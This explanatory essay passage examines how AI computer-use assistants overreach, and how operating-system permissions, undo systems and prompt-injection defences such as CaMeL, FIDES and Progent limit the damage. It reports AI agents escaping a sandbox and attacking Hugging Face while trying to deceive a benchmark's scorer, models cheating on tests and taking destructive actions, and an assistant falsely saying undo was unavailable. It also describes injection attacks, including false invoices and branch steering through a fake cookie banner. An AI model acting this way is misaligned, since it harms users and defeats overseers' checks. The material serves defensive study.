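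Evidence from ordinary use suggests that assistants take unwanted actions because they overreach while trying to complete a task. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March 2026 that they did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had observed the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and they depend on the developer being able to distinguish overreach from a model pursuing its own goals.

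It isn't always possible to tell whether an assistant overreached in doing its task or pursued a goal of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. This was extreme overreach if their task was to get a high score, but if the developers had asked for an honest attempt and the agents sought a high score anyway, the score had become a goal of their own.

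An assistant that overreaches to get invoices into a spreadsheet has no further reason to misbehave once they are there, but an assistant with its own aim would carry that aim into the next task and might have a reason to hide what it did.

### What training can change and what the model cannot know

Developers can make a model less likely to overstep. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's tests, reports rates of destructive actions in Claude Code of 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 to 25 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's output in that test, so both rates are probably much higher than in normal use. AISI also concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

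A model can't learn from training which files a particular user values. For example, two people with identical computers might both ask an assistant to free up some disk space. Each has a folder called "old_export". Ann has another copy of its contents elsewhere and Ben does not, but nothing on either machine shows this. The model receives the same input from both, so it deletes the folder with the same probability *q*. It therefore wrongly deletes Ben's folder with probability *q* and wrongly keeps Ann's with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities always add up to 1, so training can reduce one only by increasing the other.

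It can still choose the cheaper error. Suppose that leaving an unneeded folder in place costs the user *a* minutes, that losing a needed one costs *L* minutes, and that a share *w* of users in this situation need the folder. Deleting it does more good than harm on average only if

(1 − *w*) × *a* > *w* × *L*

If *a* is 1 minute and *L* is 600, deleting the folder makes sense only when fewer than about one user in 600 needs it. A well-trained model would therefore leave the folder alone unless it had strong evidence that the user didn't need it. Ann would have to delete the folder herself, and might find the assistant too cautious.

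To serve both Ann and Ben, the assistant needs to know whether each of them wants to keep the exported folder, and nothing on the disk records that. It could ask, but that would interrupt Ann about a folder she doesn't care about. It could also learn from past behaviour, for example that Ben never deletes anything he exports, but then it would have to keep more of his personal history. That history wouldn't help if this was the first folder he had exported.

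## Limiting what an assistant can reach, and undoing what it did

The computer can protect Ben's "old_export" folder even when the assistant has no way to know that he needs it. It can deny the assistant access to the folder or keep a copy that Ben can restore. Neither protection relies on the model's judgement, so both still work when the model misreads a request or follows instructions in an email.

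### Ambient authority and least privilege

Programs on most computers have ambient authority, which means the operating system decides whether a program can open a file by checking whose account it runs under, regardless of why it needs the file. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025), an article on a website about how Macs work, explains that the traditional permission system is too coarse to separate one kind of private information from another. Under that system, a photo editor has the same access to the user's mail as the mail program does.

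Ambient authority does limited harm in a photo editor because the developer decided in advance which files the program would open. An assistant's model chooses which files to open as it works, and an email it has just read can influence that choice.

The opposite principle is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. For the invoice request, that would be permission to read the past year's mail and create one file in one folder, but not to send or delete anything.

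Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, measured how far ordinary access exceeds what tasks need. They recorded what the assistant Agent S3 and a person each used to do the same OSWorld tasks. The unrestricted machine gave access to more than 400 *system calls* (the basic requests a program makes to the operating system) and more than 100,000 files. The person and the assistant each used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

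For personal data, the file count matters more than the number of system calls. Many harmless tasks need the system call that deletes a file, so blocking the three-quarters of calls that go unused would not save Ben's folder. But most files on a test machine belong to the operating system and its applications, so the file count doesn't show how many of a real user's private documents a task needs.

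A limit has to be set before the task starts, when nobody knows what the task will use. Huang and colleagues set one by recording which files, devices and calls an application uses while a person operates it, then allowing an assistant the same access when it uses that application. The model doesn't help write the list of permissions, so a prompt injection can't lengthen it. But assistants also run scripts and automation tools that people never use, and installing software or changing system settings requires separate rules because the access needed is so irregular. The researchers measured the system's speed and memory use, but not how many useful tasks its limits would block.

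### Five kinds of limit

The table lists common limits, from the weakest barrier to the strongest.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Useful tasks it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each application | Opening protected folders or controlling other programs without the user's consent | Anything the permission covers, often including deletion | Few, once the user has agreed |
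| Chosen folders | Reading or changing files elsewhere | Damage inside the folders, and data the assistant can reach through other programs | "Find that contract, wherever I saved it" |
| Separate user account | Opening the user's private files or using websites where the user is logged in | Files the user shares with the account, and the internet | Tidying the user's own desktop or mailbox |
| Sandbox | Using files, programs or network addresses that are not on a list | Misuse of anything on the list, and flaws in the operating system | Tasks whose needs nobody foresaw |
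| Virtual machine | Reaching the real computer's files and programs | Anything the user copies or logs in to inside it, and the internet | Working in the programs and windows the user already has open |

A strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, protects only what stays outside it. If the user logs in to their mail inside the virtual machine, the assistant can still write to everyone in the address book. Keeping all accounts out of the virtual machine prevents this, but leaves the assistant little to work with.

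Many sandboxes use *containers*, which give programs their own view of files and processes but share the computer's *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a flaw in one kernel is less likely to expose everything. Models have exploited security flaws in practice, as when the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first used one to reach the internet (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). Those models were taking a hacking test, so they had more reason to look for a flaw than an assistant sorting invoices would.

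Narrow limits are easier to set when the user's actions show what a program needs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) distinguishes intent from consent. When someone picks a location in a save dialogue, macOS treats the choice as intent and lets the program write there. A search tool that looks through every document can't have the user pick each file, so it needs the user's consent to open the whole folder.

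Assistants are usually in the same position as the search tool. A request like "Find my unpaid invoices" makes the user's intent clear to the model, but the operating system can't work out which files it covers, so the user has to grant access to a whole folder or more.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Macs have protected private folders from the user's own programs since 2018. The system covers Desktop, Documents, Downloads and removable storage, among other places. The *Full Disk Access* permission lifts most of these protections at once. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), when a program has trouble opening a folder, adding it to the list for this permission is usually the simplest fix. The article warns that this can leave many programs with access they don't need, and recommends checking the list from time to time.

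Apple intended Full Disk Access for backup programs, which have to copy everything. An assistant with this permission can read the user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. Bonnett (2026), in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access*, adds that the program can read, delete or send files without the user knowing, and that the permission extends to connected drives. It also exposes what other people have written to the user, without their consent.

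On 2 October 2026, after a dispute over how Meta's Muse had obtained the contents of private messages, Apple published a note to developers called *Updates to Full Disk Access in macOS*. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an extract in which Apple promised that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action", and gave the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason. Apple did not say when the change would come or how it would work.

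Tsai, who develops Mac software, objected that many programs other than backup tools need Full Disk Access because macOS offers them nothing narrower. His spam filter had to request access to the user's mail, messages and browsing history, though of these it needs only the mail. He also pointed out that users could not see what a program did with its access.

Apple's first changes arrived on 16 November in macOS 27.3 beta 2, a test version. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the new procedure. The user adds the program in System Settings, where the default button is now "Choose Folders". To grant everything instead, the user has to:

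1. click "Bypass System Protections";
2. click a separate red button for each type of data the program could reach;
3. turn on Full Disk Access;
4. enter a password and confirm the change.

A warning sign then stays beside the program's name in the settings. None of this affects permissions that users granted earlier. Someone who gave an assistant access to the whole disk in September won't see the new warnings unless they remove the program and add it again.

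In macOS 27.3 beta 2, programs could not tell macOS which folders they needed. They could only display instructions and rely on the user to select the right ones. Beta 3 partly fixed this in early December. Programs can now request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, as Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The prompts also show how many emails or messages the program could read, according to Levytam (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private*. Users may hesitate more at a prompt that mentions 40,000 emails than at one that mentions only "Mail".

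Limiting which folders an assistant can open doesn't help much if it can also operate other programs. An assistant that isn't allowed to open the mail folder can still open the Mail application and read the screen. Apple requires separate permission for this kind of control so that programs can't use it to bypass other protections. Beta 2 moves much of this control into a new setting called System & App Protection Override. Tsai (2026) shows in *System & App Protection Override* that the abilities users must confirm include "Browse As You on Websites" and "Monitor Everything You Do". An assistant that works by reading the screen and clicking probably needs this permission for most of its tasks, so its users gain least from the new folder choices.

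The changes in beta 2 also left out read-only access. Tsai would be more comfortable sharing data with a program that couldn't alter it, and the invoice request only needs to read mail. He worries less than most people about programs reading his data because he blocks most of them from the internet, so they can't pass it on. An assistant whose model runs on a company's server can't be blocked completely, because it has to send the model whatever it reads. A sandbox could allow connections to that server and block all others.

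Denying an assistant access to data can also mislead it. By default, macOS 27 denies programs access to data from other developers' applications, without showing a dialogue. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that, to the program, the refusal looks like a missing file. An assistant searching a notes application for invoices might report that there were none. An error that named the missing permission would let the assistant tell the user what to change.

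### Separate accounts and containers in Windows

Windows 11 gives each agent an account separate from the user's and an isolated desktop called Agent Workspace. Since December 2025, an agent has needed the user's explicit permission to open six personal folders, and permission for one agent doesn't extend to others (Mills, 2026, *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*). The permission covers all six folders together, so a user can't share only one.

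In October 2026 Microsoft released Execution Containers, which can set much finer limits. A developer or a company's IT department lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. The agent can't change the list. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. It may read and change the site's files but only read the server's configuration. If the agent tries to edit the configuration as a shortcut, Windows blocks the change.

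That would have stopped many of the shortcuts in Anthropic's log of overeager behaviour. But developers and administrators write the list, so a home user gets this protection only if the assistant's developer has built it in. The example is also easier than most personal tasks, because a website's files are in one place, while the documents for tomorrow's meetings could be anywhere.

Some of the design was still unfinished in October, including two additions for workplaces. Microsoft said that Entra, its system for managing work accounts, would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that Microsoft also planned policies for Intune, its tool for managing a company's computers.

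### A website's permission

A user can let an assistant into their account on a website, but the company that runs the website may still object. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's logged-in Amazon account. Perplexity argued that the assistant acts for the customer and so has the customer's permission to be there.

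In March 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to enter customers' password-protected accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had done so with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily suspended her order about a week later. Both rulings covered only what Perplexity could do until the case was decided.

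The dispute limits what a setting such as "Browse As You on Websites" can achieve. The setting lets the assistant use an account, but the site can still block the assistant, so a weekly grocery order may fail even if it worked the week before. An API avoids this problem because the site has chosen to let programs in. An API can also offer narrower access than the operating system does. Google, for instance, lets a user give a program permission to read Gmail but not to send or delete anything, which suits the invoice request.

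### Four ways to undo

Limits can't protect the files an assistant has to change. For those, the user needs a way back.

**Version history** keeps earlier versions of a document, so the user can restore yesterday's text after an assistant has rewritten it. Only some programs and storage services offer it, so a shell command that overwrites a spreadsheet on the local disk may leave no earlier version.

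A **snapshot** records a whole disk at one moment. The computer keeps the existing data and writes later changes elsewhere, so a snapshot takes up little space until many files have changed. Restoring the whole disk removes the user's work since the snapshot along with the assistant's changes, so it is often better to retrieve single files.

A **trial copy** lets the assistant work without changing the original. The user or a program then checks the result and either keeps or discards it. Programmers already work this way with branches in a coding project, and the same approach suits a spreadsheet or a folder of photographs.

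A **held draft** is a message, order or form that the assistant prepares but can't send. It is the only one of the four that helps with actions that have effects outside the computer.

Being able to undo an action can make it worth taking. In the earlier example, deleting the folder made sense only if fewer than about one user in 600 needed it. If Ben can restore the folder in 5 minutes, deleting it makes sense if fewer than one user in six needs it. The assistant can then tidy Ann's computer without doing Ben much harm.

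Moving a folder to the bin would not free up the disk space Ann and Ben wanted, because the folder takes up as much room there as before. The assistant would have to move it to another drive or online storage, or the computer would have to permanently delete it after some weeks. In the second case, Ben would have to notice the folder was missing before it was deleted, but someone may open an old export only once a year.

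The user also has to know that undo is available, and an assistant may wrongly say it isn't, as Replit's did. The assistant must not be able to destroy the means of recovery. With Full Disk Access it can reach a connected backup drive, and with the user's ordinary permissions it can usually empty the bin. A backup that the assistant's account can't modify keeps recovery possible in both cases.

### Copying a whole workspace

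Most undo systems restore files but not open programs. A half-completed web form, an unsaved drawing or the arrangement of a dozen browser tabs exists only in memory. TClone, a Linux system built by Huang and colleagues, copies all of it, so the assistant can work in one copy while the user keeps working in the other.

TClone keeps the user's workspace in a container. When the assistant begins a task, the system briefly freezes the container and records which programs are running and how they are connected. It then recreates those programs in a second container. At first both containers share memory and files. When a program in either one changes something, the kernel makes a private copy of just that part, a method called *copy-on-write*. Each container has its own windows, cursor and clipboard, so the user and the assistant don't interfere with each other.

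The system offers three operations:

- *fork* makes another copy, so that the assistant can try several approaches;
- *rollback* returns one copy to an earlier state without affecting the rest;
- *commit* moves chosen results into the user's workspace.

Committing is simple if the assistant alone has made changes. If the user has edited the same file meanwhile, TClone has to merge the two versions, and it can prompt a person about conflicts and sensitive locations.

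Older tools can also copy a workspace, but slowly. Huang and colleagues compared TClone with KVM, which copies a whole virtual machine, and CRIU, which saves a container to disk and restores it. They tested all three on 229 tasks that require various software tools and on the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, using a mid-range desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| TClone compared with | Copying the workspace | Whole task |
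|---|---|---|
| KVM | Up to 4.9 times as fast | Up to 1.9 times as fast |
| CRIU | Up to 3.4 times as fast | Up to 1.5 times as fast |

These ratios give a rough idea of how much time copying takes. Suppose it takes a share *f* of the whole task under KVM. If copying becomes 4.9 times as fast and nothing else changes, the new time is

1 − *f* + *f*/4.9

of the old one. A task that runs 1.9 times as fast takes 1/1.9, or about 0.53, of its old time, so *f* is about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.47 for CRIU. With TClone, copying still takes between a fifth and a quarter of the time. All four ratios are best cases and may come from different tasks, so these shares are only approximate.

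TClone's advantage over CRIU is greatest when many copies are kept running. Making 16 simultaneous copies took more than 50 seconds with CRIU and about 10 with TClone. The copies used about 14 gigabytes of memory with CRIU and 9 with TClone, which is still a lot for a home computer.

Someone who only wants a restore point before each task needs far fewer copies, so the older tools limit them less than the table suggests. Assistants that try several approaches and keep the best are the ones that need many copies. Choosing among complete attempts helped Agent S3, but previewing single actions made little difference in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

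TClone also needs a modified Linux kernel, so people with a Mac or a Windows computer can't use it yet. The tests showed that copying can be fast enough for everyday use, but they didn't measure how often rollback would have rescued a user's work.

### What a restored disk cannot recall

TClone closes connections to outside servers whenever it makes a copy, because a server can't treat two copies as the same visitor. Each copy then has to reconnect. Without further restrictions, an assistant that tries a task in four copies could send the same email four times, and rolling back the copies wouldn't unsend any of them. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest restricting a copy's network access, delaying its outside actions or asking for approval. Restricting network access stops the assistant from trying anything that needs the web.

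How much an undo system can do depends on the action. An action is *reversible* if the user can restore the earlier state completely. It is *compensable* if a second action can make up for most of the effect, though usually with some downside. Otherwise it is *irreversible*.

| Action | Type | What the user can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Move or rename a file | Reversible | Move it back |
| Edit a document that has version history | Reversible | Restore the earlier version |
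| Change a system setting | Reversible | Change it back, if something recorded the old value |
| Delete a file with a shell command | Reversible with a snapshot or backup, otherwise usually irreversible | Restore the copy |
| Order groceries | Compensable | Cancel or return them, perhaps for a fee |
| Invite guests to a calendar event | Compensable | Cancel it, though the guests have seen both messages |
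| Pay the wrong person | Compensable if the recipient or bank cooperates | Ask for the money back |
| Send an email | Irreversible | Send a correction |
| Submit a form to a public body | Irreversible | Write to explain the mistake |
| Upload a private document to a website | Irreversible | Ask the site to delete it, without knowing who has read it |

An action can become harder to undo over time. A grocery order is easy to cancel until the shop packs it, and a deleted file can be recovered only until its last backup expires. The size of the harm also matters. Most people would rather send a clumsy email they can't take back than lose a year of photographs, even if they could restore the photographs from a backup in a weekend.

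The table also shows why protecting the disk alone can't make an assistant safe. Operator's egg order and the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police both left the computer immediately. Holding each as a draft would have given someone a chance to stop it.

Many mail programs briefly hold messages before sending them. Gmail can wait up to 30 seconds, which helps a person who spots a mistake just after clicking but does little for someone who has delegated the work and isn't looking. An assistant's drafts would have to wait until the user next checks them, perhaps at the end of the day. That delay is usually fine for a reply to a landlord, but a request to book the last free pitch at a campsite may go out too late.

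## Fixing the rules before the assistant reads untrusted text

If an assistant holds every email and payment as a draft, the user has to review each one. Several designs try to let the safe ones proceed without review by setting rules for what the assistant may do before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against those rules. A prompt injection may still mislead the model, but the model can only request actions, and the code blocks any request that breaks the rules.

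Training a model to ignore injected text does not guarantee that it will. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls stopping 99 per cent of attacks "a failing grade" in security. Rules in code avoid that problem only if they cover the right things, and deciding what to cover is much of the difficulty.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) described the best-known design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the task and can use tools but never sees the content of emails or web pages. The other reads that content but has no tools.

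Willison's pattern had a gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The second model has to read the notes to find the address, so anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows its original plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from:

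1. **The planner writes a program.** It sees only the user's request and the available tools, and it writes the steps in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. **An interpreter runs the program.** This is ordinary software, and it makes the tool calls itself.
3. **The second model extracts values.** When the program needs something from an email, such as an address, the interpreter gives the text to the model without tools and stores its answer in a variable.
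4. **The interpreter labels every value.** The label records where the value came from and who may read it. An address that the second model took from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
5. **The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call.** The policy is a short function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for email might require a trusted recipient.

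Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat applications, with instructions planted in some of the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system.

Other teams that ran the released code also found that it stopped nearly all attacks, but they measured a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports a completion rate of about 30 per cent using the small model GPT-4o-mini, less than half the rate for the same model without protection. The choice of model and the way each team adapted the code probably explain much of the gap. CaMeL needs a planner that can write a correct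 program for data it hasn't seen, which is hard for a small model.

### Paying the invoice Anna sent

Suppose the user types "pay the invoice Anna sent". A planner might write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the model without tools:

```
invoice = find_email(sender=contacts["Anna"], about="invoice")
account = ask_reader("Which account should receive the money?", invoice)
amount  = ask_reader("How much is due?", invoice)
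send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

The interpreter treats the decision to make a payment as trusted because it comes from the user, and Anna's email address as trusted because it comes from the user's contacts. It treats the account number and the amount as untrusted because they come from the email.

A strict sample rule for this kind of call in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) forbids a payment if an untrusted source supplied the recipient or the amount. It would block payment of every invoice that arrives by email. A more useful rule would let the amount come from the email but require the account to match one the user has already saved for Anna.

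Under the looser rule, if an email contains a false invoice with a thief's account number, the interpreter blocks the payment because the account isn't on the saved list, even if the second model treats the email as genuine. If the email also contains an instruction to forward last year's bank statements, that instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards anything.

A wrong amount on a genuine invoice still passes. If the second model reads 1,250 euros as 7,250, the account still matches, so the interpreter sends 7,250 euros. The label correctly records that the amount came from Anna's invoice, but it doesn't show whether it is right. The same thing happens if Anna mistypes the amount. A limit of 2,000 euros would stop this payment but would allow one of 1,520 euros. The rule does ensure that any excess goes to Anna, who can return it.

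Restricting an answer's type protects less than comparing the answer with a saved value, because a thief's account number is also a valid account number. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, show the same problem with email. They tried ten difficult attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 with its maker's standard protections switched on. In the two that succeeded, the model sent a sales report to an address that resembled a colleague's. Checking the recipient against the user's contacts would have caught both.

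### Tracking information as it moves

FIDES, a Microsoft design, uses an older security method called *information-flow control*. Ordinary permissions determine only whether a program may use a file or a tool. Information-flow control also tracks the data afterwards, through every copy and calculation.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether an outsider could have influenced it, and the other records who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result is marked as open to outside influence if any of its sources was, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Anna and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carla may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

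FIDES checks two rules. It allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. It allows a message to a set of recipients *R* only if

*R* ⊆ *S*

where *S* is the set of people who may read everything in the message. Depending on the tool, a policy can require one rule or both, and can apply the first to some arguments and not others. For a chat message, for example, it can require a trusted recipient but accept text that came from a web page.

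CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, whereas FIDES chooses one step at a time. FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name to keep the text away from the planner. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without receiving its contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the planner can send an isolated model a question with only a few possible answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request.

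Costa and colleagues let policies accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because one bit is unlikely to carry an attack. Seip and colleagues object that one bit can be enough to make the planner take a path the attacker prefers. The harm depends on the question. If the assistant gets a false "yes" to "Is Anna's invoice due today?", it pays her early. A false "yes" to "Is this Anna's account?" would send the money to a thief, so code should answer that question by comparing the two account numbers.

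On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant running GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on. Averaged over the four kinds of application, the ordinary assistant completed 84 per cent of tasks without protection and 42 per cent with the same policy checks. FIDES completed 50 per cent with the checks, so its isolated model and hidden variables recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES's lead over the ordinary assistant with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

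The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the assistant's choices. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the user's balance is above 1,000 euros, the supplier learns something about the balance from receiving an email at all.

### A list of permitted actions for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request before the assistant starts and writes a list of permitted tool calls. An entry can restrict the arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages to only one person. Ordinary code then blocks every call that isn't on the list. This approach puts less emphasis on where the values in a call come from.

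Some tasks need permissions that nobody could have foreseen, so the model can propose a new list as it learns more. A program that solves logical formulas then compares the two lists. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the old list allows and *A*(*P′*) the set that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. An injected instruction may persuade the model to propose a new permission, but it can't add that permission silently.

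In the example of Anna's invoice, the first list might allow payments to any account because the user's request doesn't mention one. The assistant could then pay a false invoice. If the list allows no payments, Progent has to request a new permission after the assistant reads the invoice, and someone has to notice that the account is wrong. A permanent rule that allows payments only to saved accounts would avoid both problems.

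On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent and had little effect on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the system approve every proposed expansion. When a person reviewed the lists instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval.

*Kairos* (2026) compares Progent and CaMeL using GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Progent and 0.4 per cent against CaMeL, but while under attack Progent completed 70 per cent of the user's tasks and CaMeL completed 37 per cent.

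| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixes in advance | The whole program and the policies | The policies | The first list of permitted calls |
| What it guarantees | Untrusted text can't add a step, and each call obeys the policy on where its values came from | Each call obeys the policies on trust and on who may read the data | The list can't grow without approval |
| What it assumes | A trustworthy request, correct labels and suitable policies | The same | A trustworthy request, a suitable first list and a careful approver |
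| A false invoice in Anna's name | Fails if the policy requires a saved account | Fails if the policy requires a saved account | Fails if the list names the right account |

All three trust the user's request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) treats as a weakness in CaMeL. Someone who pastes a stranger's email into the request also pastes in any instructions it contains. None of the three guarantees an accurate answer. An email could make the isolated model return an empty summary without breaking any rule about actions.

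### Why screens are harder

A policy can check the recipient and amount in a call to `send_money`, but it can't check what a click will do, because a click gives only a position on the screen. When a mail program is open, the screen also mixes the program's own buttons with text and pictures that a stranger sent. The planner must base each click on what appeared after the last one, so the stranger's text can't be kept out by hiding the whole screen.

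*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to computer use by having the planner write one program in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects on screen. As the program runs, an isolated model describes the screen. Another model then answers a fixed question about the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answer determines which branch runs. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

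The researchers report that their system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The protected version solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31, or 28 per cent, in a single attempt. A user's computer doesn't reset between attempts, so 28 per cent is the better guide to everyday use.

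The reported improvement of up to 19 per cent for small models also depends on repeated attempts. UI-TARS solved 60 of 339 tasks without protection. The protected system solved 77 when it had three attempts at each task, but 51 when it had one.

The fixed program stops an attacker from adding steps but not from influencing which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie banner. The program already had a step for closing cookie banners, so the assistant clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. The researchers compared the screenshot with the page's code and asked a second model to confirm each click, but some versions of the attack defeated both defences. They did not use CaMeL's policies on where values come from, because clicks carry too little meaning for such rules.

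Seip and colleagues instead let the planner see part of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with everything masked, then uses rules based on the accessibility tree to reveal the parts that outsiders can't change, such as a mail program's menus. It blocks clicks anywhere else. A masked value, such as an address, must be checked against an independent source, such as the user's contacts, before the planner can use it. The value can't influence what the check requires.

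No tested attack succeeded against SA-CUA or the computer-use version of CaMeL. On 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, the unprotected assistant completed 21, SA-CUA 14 and the CaMeL version 3. SA-CUA completed fewer tasks than the unprotected assistant partly because it masks too much. In a separate test of the masking, it hid more than half of the items that were safe to show. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected assistant, or 4.2 times as many when stored text was reused.

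### Tasks that depend on what the assistant reads

If the user asks the assistant to "do what Pam asks in her last message", the planner can't write the steps until something has read the message. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data. The sequence depends on the data in 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but in 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the chat tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which is also what an attacker tries to make an assistant do with a prompt injection.

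Costa and colleagues say that most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were therefore intended. They think a planner that knew the rules could complete more tasks by looking for a permitted route. For example, if the user wants a password-reset link, the planner could consider only links from trusted senders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests relaxing the restrictions for documents whose origin the system can verify, such as signed instructions from a software maker.

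Foerster and colleagues reply that tasks on a screen depend less on the data than they seem to. Handling a cookie banner or recovering from a failed click works the same way in many tasks, so developers can give the planner these routines in advance. Adding such guidance raised UI-TARS's result on its 60 tasks from 11 to 35, with three attempts at each. The researchers expect better planners to close more of the gap. In their tests, the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of screen-reading model.

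Some requests give the assistant nothing to check against. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding and buying a laptop that meets some condition, when only the seller's description shows whether the laptop meets it. They call such restrictions "the price of safety". If a request is merely vague, their system asks the user for more detail at the start. The user must describe the answer well enough for the system to check it, but doesn't have to know it.

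### Who writes the rules

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison doubts that most people can do this, since he finds Amazon's cloud permission settings difficult after two decades of work on application security. Progent has a model write the list and leaves the user to review occasional expansions of it. *ToolFence* (2026) also has a model write the rules for each task, but it relies on reviewed tool descriptions that mark which arguments are sensitive. One expert could mark the recipient in a payment tool as sensitive for everyone who uses the tool.

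Labels must also persist when the assistant saves a file. Otherwise, an invoice it downloads on Monday could pass as the user's own document on Tuesday. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for assistants, stores the labels with each file and prevents the assistant's commands from changing them. Flowsh also gives each output the labels of everything that may have influenced it. A spreadsheet that combines forty emailed invoices with the user's own notes therefore becomes untrusted as a whole, and so does anything the assistant later makes from it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe.

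If Anna really has changed banks, the rule that protects the user from false invoices also blocks her genuine one. Her new account number arrives by email, as a thief's would, and nothing on the computer confirms that it is hers. The assistant has to refuse the payment or ask the user. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that frequent questions lead to user fatigue, in which people approve whatever they are asked to approve.

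## When an assistant should ask first

Given Anna's new account number, the assistant can pay the invoice, leave it unpaid or ask the user. Asking seems safest, but each question takes some of the user's time and protects them only if they read it before answering.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz proposed a rule for when software should act, ask or do nothing. He was responding to debates like the one between Shneiderman and Maes. He thought software could combine automation with direct manipulation if it weighed how likely the user was to want its help against how much harm a wrong guess would do.

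His test program, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's mail program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked the user. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

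LookOut could act on a guess because a wrong one only put an unwanted window on the screen. Under the same rule, an assistant must be much more certain before it makes a payment or deletes a folder without asking.

### The rule with numbers

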